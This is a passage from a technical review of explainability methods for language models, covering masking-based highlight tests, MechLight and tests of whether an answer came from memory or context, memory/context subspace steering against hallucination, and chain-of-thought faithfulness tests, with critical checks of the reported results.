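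They also ran no study with human readers. They argue that automatic tests are cheap and repeatable, and can reject bad explanations before anyone pays for a human study. They add that human studies have sometimes given conflicting results, and that earlier work found a strong correlation between automated simulatability and human judgements.

This defence is convincing for faithfulness, which people can't observe, but weaker for simulatability. A fine-tuned copy of BERT can learn from thousands of examples what a pattern of symbols and rank numbers means, whereas a person reads only a handful of explanations and may need them to make sense as phrases. The results also change with the format, which is a reason to be cautious about what the second model is learning.

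### Unnatural inputs

Masking words creates unnatural inputs, which can distort a test of an explanation. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then tests an explanation by masking the word. The model never learned from its training data what to predict for a mask, so its prediction depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights, and the explanation's score then depends on them too.

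Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. Replacing words with mask tokens, as Sun and colleagues did, and blocking attention to the removed words hurt accuracy least. Adding randomly masked copies of the examples during training worked better. It lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs. It also made explanations look worse. The comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points, so part of what these tests measure in ordinary models is probably a reaction to strange inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and includes such training in its definition of faithfulness, under which a masking test is valid only if the model saw masked inputs in training.

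Retraining changes the model, which is a problem when explaining a system already in use. Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and run the test in two ways, either deleting the words outside the explanation or replacing them with words from other examples. Each time, they compare the explanation with 50 random sets of the same size. In their illustration, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive, and 50% confident with no text. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, its confidence is 72%, so these words preserve (72 − 50) / (78 − 50), or 79%, of the effect and beat 92% of the random sets. When the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the same two words preserve 39% of the effect and beat 68% of the random sets.

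In real tests on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, the difference was sometimes much larger. Attention highlights for Llama-3.2 on SNLI beat 86% of random sets with deletion but only 43% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5, the figure was about 77% with either method. In 18 of 56 deletion set-ups, the explanations were worse than random. Most of these set-ups used gradients, which tended to give high scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

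Basu and Chakraborty criticise Sun and colleagues for treating the way of removing words as a minor detail. That choice could have affected the comparison between spans and tokens. Keeping spans preserves whole phrases, while keeping the same number of single tokens leaves scattered words that look less like normal text. Masking scattered tokens also damages more phrases than masking a few spans. The first effect would help spans on sufficiency and the second would help tokens on comprehensiveness, which matches the results. Sun and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing each unit with random selections of the same kind. In that comparison, tokens look better on sufficiency than their number of wins suggests, because they always beat random tokens while spans struggled against random spans on FEVER.

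Comparing deletion scores between models requires a further correction. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on how a model works, so a higher score for one model may not mean a better explanation. It proposes a normalised score, which takes a lot of computation. The counts for tokens, pairs and spans don't need this correction because they compare units within the same model.

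### Highlights for generative models

A classifier makes one prediction per input, but a generative model makes a new one for every token it writes. Each prediction needs its own scores, which can change from one token to the next. Masking also works less well on generative models. In a small test with GPT-2, Basu and Chakraborty found that attention highlights beat 60% of random sets when tokens were deleted but only 13% when they were replaced with mask tokens, because the masks produced degenerate outputs. The procedure that Sun and colleagues used for BERT would therefore need changes to work on these models.

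Huang and Chan hide words at random by setting their internal representations to zero, and measure the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. For longer outputs, they repeat this at every fifth token. They tested eight methods on Llama and Mistral models with 7–8 billion parameters. On sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Either the models need a lot of context to do the task, or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

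New scoring methods still rely on such tests. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which adds curvature information to token scores for generative models, reports the best results on five measures, all based on deleting or inserting tokens.

Highlights can also guide a model's free-text explanations. Sun describes two systems from the Copenhagen group and its collaborators that do this. One of them, G-TEx, feeds highlights into a model through an added network layer and trains it to write explanations. These explanations were more faithful than those from ordinary fine-tuning. Highlighting pairs of tokens or spans helped more when the model had to relate two sentences, while highlighting single tokens worked best when it had to pick the more sensible of two statements.

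CLUE explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain by using span pairs to show agreements and conflicts between a claim and several pieces of evidence. One version steers the model's attention towards the spans, and the other only mentions them in the prompt. Steering produced more faithful explanations, but people rated the prompt-only ones as more helpful. Sun suspects that the extracted spans were too fragmentary and left out context that readers wanted.

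## Telling whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text

A removal test can't compare a highlight with the correct one, because nobody knows for certain which words the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* by building questions whose answers show whether they came from memory or the supplied text.

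The researchers first ask the model a question without any passage, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the model answers Newport. They then add a made-up passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers Ankara, it must have taken this from the passage. If it still answers Newport, they conclude that it relied on memory.

This method only works if the memory answer doesn't appear in the passage, so the researchers dropped passages that contained it. That is hard to do reliably. In their own example, the passage describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales", and the club's name contains "Newport", so a model could have copied that answer from the text. "Ankara" is much safer evidence that the model used the passage, because only the passage suggests it.

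### Four set-ups and three questions

| Set-up | What the passages claim | Competing answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting | Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara | Newport (memory), Ankara |
| Irrelevant | The wrestling company WWE has its headquarters in Santiago | Newport (memory), Santiago |
| Double-Conflicting | One passage places the club in Ankara, the other in Calgary | Ankara, Calgary |
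| Mixed | WWE is in Santiago; the club is in Ankara | Santiago, Ankara |

Sun and colleagues also ran both two-passage set-ups with the passages in reverse order. They used five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Two of their four datasets have one-sentence passages, and the other two have passages at least ten times as long.

They then asked three questions about each highlight:

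- Did the answer come from memory or from the passage? The measure is how much of the uncertainty about the source disappears once an observer sees the five highest scores in the passage. If both sources are equally common, and the scores let the observer guess correctly 76% of the time instead of 50%, the uncertainty falls by about 20%.
- Which of two passages did the model use? Among the five top tokens, the researchers subtract the average rank of those in the used passage from the average rank of those in the other. If tokens from the used passage rank first, second and fourth, and tokens from the other rank third and fifth, the margin is 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. A positive margin means that the highlight favours the right passage.
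- Which token supplied the answer? The measure is one divided by the rank of the answer token, averaged over all questions. If "Ankara" ranks third, the score is 1/3.

They tested four methods. Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a meaningless padding token and measures how far the model's score for its answer falls. Two others, integrated gradients and attention weights, also appeared in the earlier comparison of tokens and spans. The fourth, MechLight, is new.

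### MechLight

MechLight uses logits, which are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Each attention head adds something to these scores. In the Newport example, the method works as follows:

1. For every head in every layer, calculate how much its output adds directly to the logit of "Ankara" and to the logit of "Newport".
2. Subtract one from the other to see which answer the head favours:

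$$S_{\text{head}} = \text{logit}_{\text{head}}(\text{Ankara}) - \text{logit}_{\text{head}}(\text{Newport})$$

3. If the model answered Ankara, pick the head with the highest score. If it answered Newport, pick the head with the lowest.
4. Highlight the tokens that this head attends to when the model produces its answer.

Suppose one head adds 2.0 to "Ankara" and 1.8 to "Newport", while another adds 1.1 to "Ankara" and subtracts 0.4 from "Newport". The first head adds more to "Ankara", but it raises "Newport" almost as much, so its score is only 0.2. The second scores 1.5, so MechLight would pick it.

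MechLight needs both candidate answers, which limits its use outside the test. A user can get the memory answer by asking the question again without the passage. If the two answers differ, as with Ankara and Newport, the comparison has already shown that the passage mattered, and a highlight only helps find which part of it did. If the model gives its memory answer even with the passage, someone has to work out which answer the passage supports. If memory and passage agree, there is no second answer to subtract.

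Step 3 causes a problem for the evaluation because it uses different heads for answers from the passage and answers from memory. If one head usually attends to the passage and the other to the question, the source can be identified from their scores even if the scores contain no information about the particular case. The other methods use only the model's answer, so MechLight has an unfair advantage on the first two questions. The third question is less affected because it covers only answers that came from a passage.

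### Results

| Measure | MechLight | Feature ablation | Integrated gradients | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty removed, one conflicting passage | 16.5% | 19.8% | about 9% | about 9% |
| Uncertainty removed, two passages | 24.9% | 17.9% | lower | lower |
| Answer-token score, one conflicting passage | 0.345 | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.147 |
| Answer-token score, two passages | 0.526 | varied widely | 0.436 | 0.162 |

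Sun and colleagues conclude that MechLight was the best method overall. Feature ablation removed more uncertainty when there was one conflicting passage, but its results varied greatly between models and datasets. MechLight did better when the passage was irrelevant or when there were two passages.

The uncertainty figures are more useful for ranking the methods than as absolute amounts. The researchers say they estimated them by comparing each case with the five most similar ones. With so few, even scores unrelated to the source would appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty if both sources were equally common. Two methods were well below that, so the actual calculation may have differed from the description. A random baseline would have made the figures easier to interpret. A second measure, which trains a small classifier to predict the source, showed similar trends.

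Integrated gradients gave little information about the source but came close to MechLight at finding the answer token. This may be because they highlight a likely answer in the passage whether or not the model used it. The paper's conclusion that they provide "no value" for making context use transparent is therefore too strong. Attention did poorly on all three questions.

Sun and colleagues were surprised by these weak results because both methods score high on faithfulness, but their own faithfulness results only partly support that reasoning. With one conflicting passage, attention was the most comprehensive of the four methods for Qwen2.5-7B on both datasets they checked, but the least comprehensive for Pythia-6.9B. MechLight was less comprehensive than feature ablation in all four combinations of model and dataset, yet it did better on most of the questions about sources. A high comprehensiveness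 score evidently doesn't guarantee that a highlight shows where an answer came from.

### Long passages and position bias

All the methods got worse as passages got longer. On ConflictQA, one of the two datasets with long passages, they struggled to rank the answer token even among the top ten.

The researchers looked at 50 failures per dataset in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but none of the top five tokens matched the answer. With short passages, the highlighted tokens in about a third of the failures included punctuation or generic words such as "The". With long passages, they often included names or descriptions near the answer. In many failures, they also included question words such as "What" and "Who".

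With two long passages, the methods also had opposite position biases. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, which is closer to the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. If the model took "Calgary" from the second passage, MechLight could wrongly point to the first. The biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so the content didn't cause them. The models' own sensitivity to position can't fully explain the biases either, because the methods were applied to the same models and erred in opposite directions.

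In her thesis, Sun concludes that current highlights are not reliable indicators of context use, and that a single attention head may miss part of what determined an answer. MechLight also ignores the MLP layers, which may contribute to answers from memory even if their neurons only partly explain those answers. Attention weights show which tokens a head attended to, but they don't prove that the information there changed the answer.

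### Conflicts in retrieved text

Made-up contradictions make it easy to tell which source an answer came from, but they are less common in practice. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, including Atanasova and Augenstein, collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sources and retrieved passages about them from the web for *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024). Their dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 pairs of claims and passages. About half of the passages did not clearly support or refute the claim, or contained too little information to judge it.

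Hagström and colleagues counted a conflict when a model's judgement of a claim without evidence contradicted the passage. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact and 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA, both of which Sun and colleagues later used. In DRUID, which contains retrieved passages, the figure was 58% of the supporting passages. That is hard to reconcile with their description of conflicts as "rare" in retrieved data, though the 58% leaves out all the passages that neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the claim.

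The models also behaved differently on the synthetic datasets, where a refuting passage often made a model *less* likely to reject the claim. This rarely happened with DRUID. Hagström and colleagues therefore question whether findings about model internals from synthetic data apply to real text. MechLight's method for scoring heads comes from one of the studies they name, by Qinan Yu and others in 2023.

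### Why one direction is not enough

Memory and context can complement each other, as in the riots example, where the model needs both. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) tried to measure each contribution separately in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*.

They worked with hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and its position along any one direction is a single number. Minder and others had previously found a direction along which shifting the hidden state makes the model rely more on context or more on memory.

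If *c* is the contribution of context and *p* that of parametric memory, the reading along one direction is

$$r = a\,c + b\,p$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the direction. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is −1. A token with *c* = 2 and *p* = 1 gives a reading of 1, but so does a token with *c* = 6 and *p* = 5. The reading can't distinguish weak use of both sources from strong use of both. Any other direction that responds to both sources has the same problem, because a change in *c* can always cancel out a change in *p*. A knob is adequate when one source wins, but not when the model combines them.

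Islam and colleagues instead use two directions at right angles, one for context and one for memory, so that each reading is independent of the other. They learn the directions as follows:

1. Give the model the same question and passage with three different instructions: use only the context, ignore the context, or consider it.
2. Copy hidden states from one run into another, layer by layer, to find the layers where this switches the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were in the middle of the network.
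3. Train the memory direction so that copying only that component from the "ignore the context" run produces the memory answer.
4. Train the context direction in the same way, using the "only the context" run and the context answer.

They convert the readings into shares by ignoring their signs and dividing each by the total. With a context reading of 1 and a memory reading of 3, memory has a share of 75%. This means that the hidden state lies further along the memory direction than the context direction, not that 75% of the answer came from memory.

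The researchers learned the directions on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and applied them to four datasets using Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7–9 billion parameters. Directions learned from another dataset, StrategyQA, were nearly the same. Answers lay further along the context direction when the passage contradicted the model's memory, and further along the memory direction when the two agreed.

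In a check with different amounts of context, the context reading rose as it should, from 0.24 with no context to 0.58 with the first 50 tokens and 0.87 with the full text, but it wasn't zero without context. The memory reading fell from 0.82 to 0.65, then rose to 0.85, which Islam and colleagues take as a sign that the full context activates both sources.

They also report that two directions capture almost all the variation between the hidden states of answer tokens. These directions need not correspond to memory and context, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Changing the hidden states and seeing how the answers change is a better test.

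### Hallucination, chain-of-thought and steering

Islam and colleagues set the two readings by hand and checked whether the model gave the same answer as when told which source to use. The answers matched in 83–96% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and setting. This is good evidence that the directions affect which source the model follows, at least on short questions.

The evidence on hallucination is weaker. The paper describes hallucinated responses as strongly aligned with memory. But on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses in which people marked unsupported statements, the average memory share was 0.54 for hallucinated examples and 0.51 for the others. A difference this small would be of little use for detecting individual hallucinations. The data also covered only Llama, one of the three models.

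The researchers then moved the readings towards the averages for non-hallucinated examples, regenerated 450 responses and had a larger Llama model judge them:

| Change | Hallucinated responses out of 450 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 243 |
| Less memory | 202 |
| More context | 221 |
| Both | 193 |

The combined change removed about a fifth of the hallucinations. The paper reports a p-value of 0.048 for adding context alone, but the Fisher test it names gives about 0.16 on these counts, so that drop may be due to chance. The combined drop is still significant, with a p-value of about 0.001. A comparison with equally large changes in random directions would show how much of the combined drop depends on memory in particular.

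ReDeEP, a rival method, produced a net improvement in 73 of the 450 cases, compared with 50 for the memory direction. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that this direction is therefore not the only cause of hallucination and does not fully explain it. Augenstein similarly reports that her group found no clear winner when it compared techniques for changing how models use context, from simple prompts to internal interventions.

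Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, barely changed the context reading for the final answer but lowered the memory reading on three of the four datasets, all except OpenBookQA. This suggests that written reasoning can make a model rely less on memory, though it doesn't show that the reasoning faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

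### Testing written reasoning

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared two ways to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Context-based tests mostly alter the written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. Parameter-based tests make the model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step and check whether the answer changes. The paper's framework, FaithMATE, samples several chains of reasoning per question and scores them with one test. It then trains the model on the best chains, in some runs contrasting them with the worst, and applies the other tests.

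Training for the parameter-based test improved context-based scores in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training for context-based tests improved the parameter-based score in 40 of 48 (83%). The gains in the second direction were much more uneven, ranging from about a fifth to four fifths of what direct training achieved. Training on inserted mistakes lowered scores on the paraphrasing test, which checks that rewording the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, in 8 of 12 cases. The researchers recommend the parameter-based test as the more reliable training target. But gains on several tests don't prove that the reasoning became more faithful, since there is no correct account of the model's reasoning to compare it with. Sun also cites a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and others in which even unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text changed the parameter-based scores substantially.
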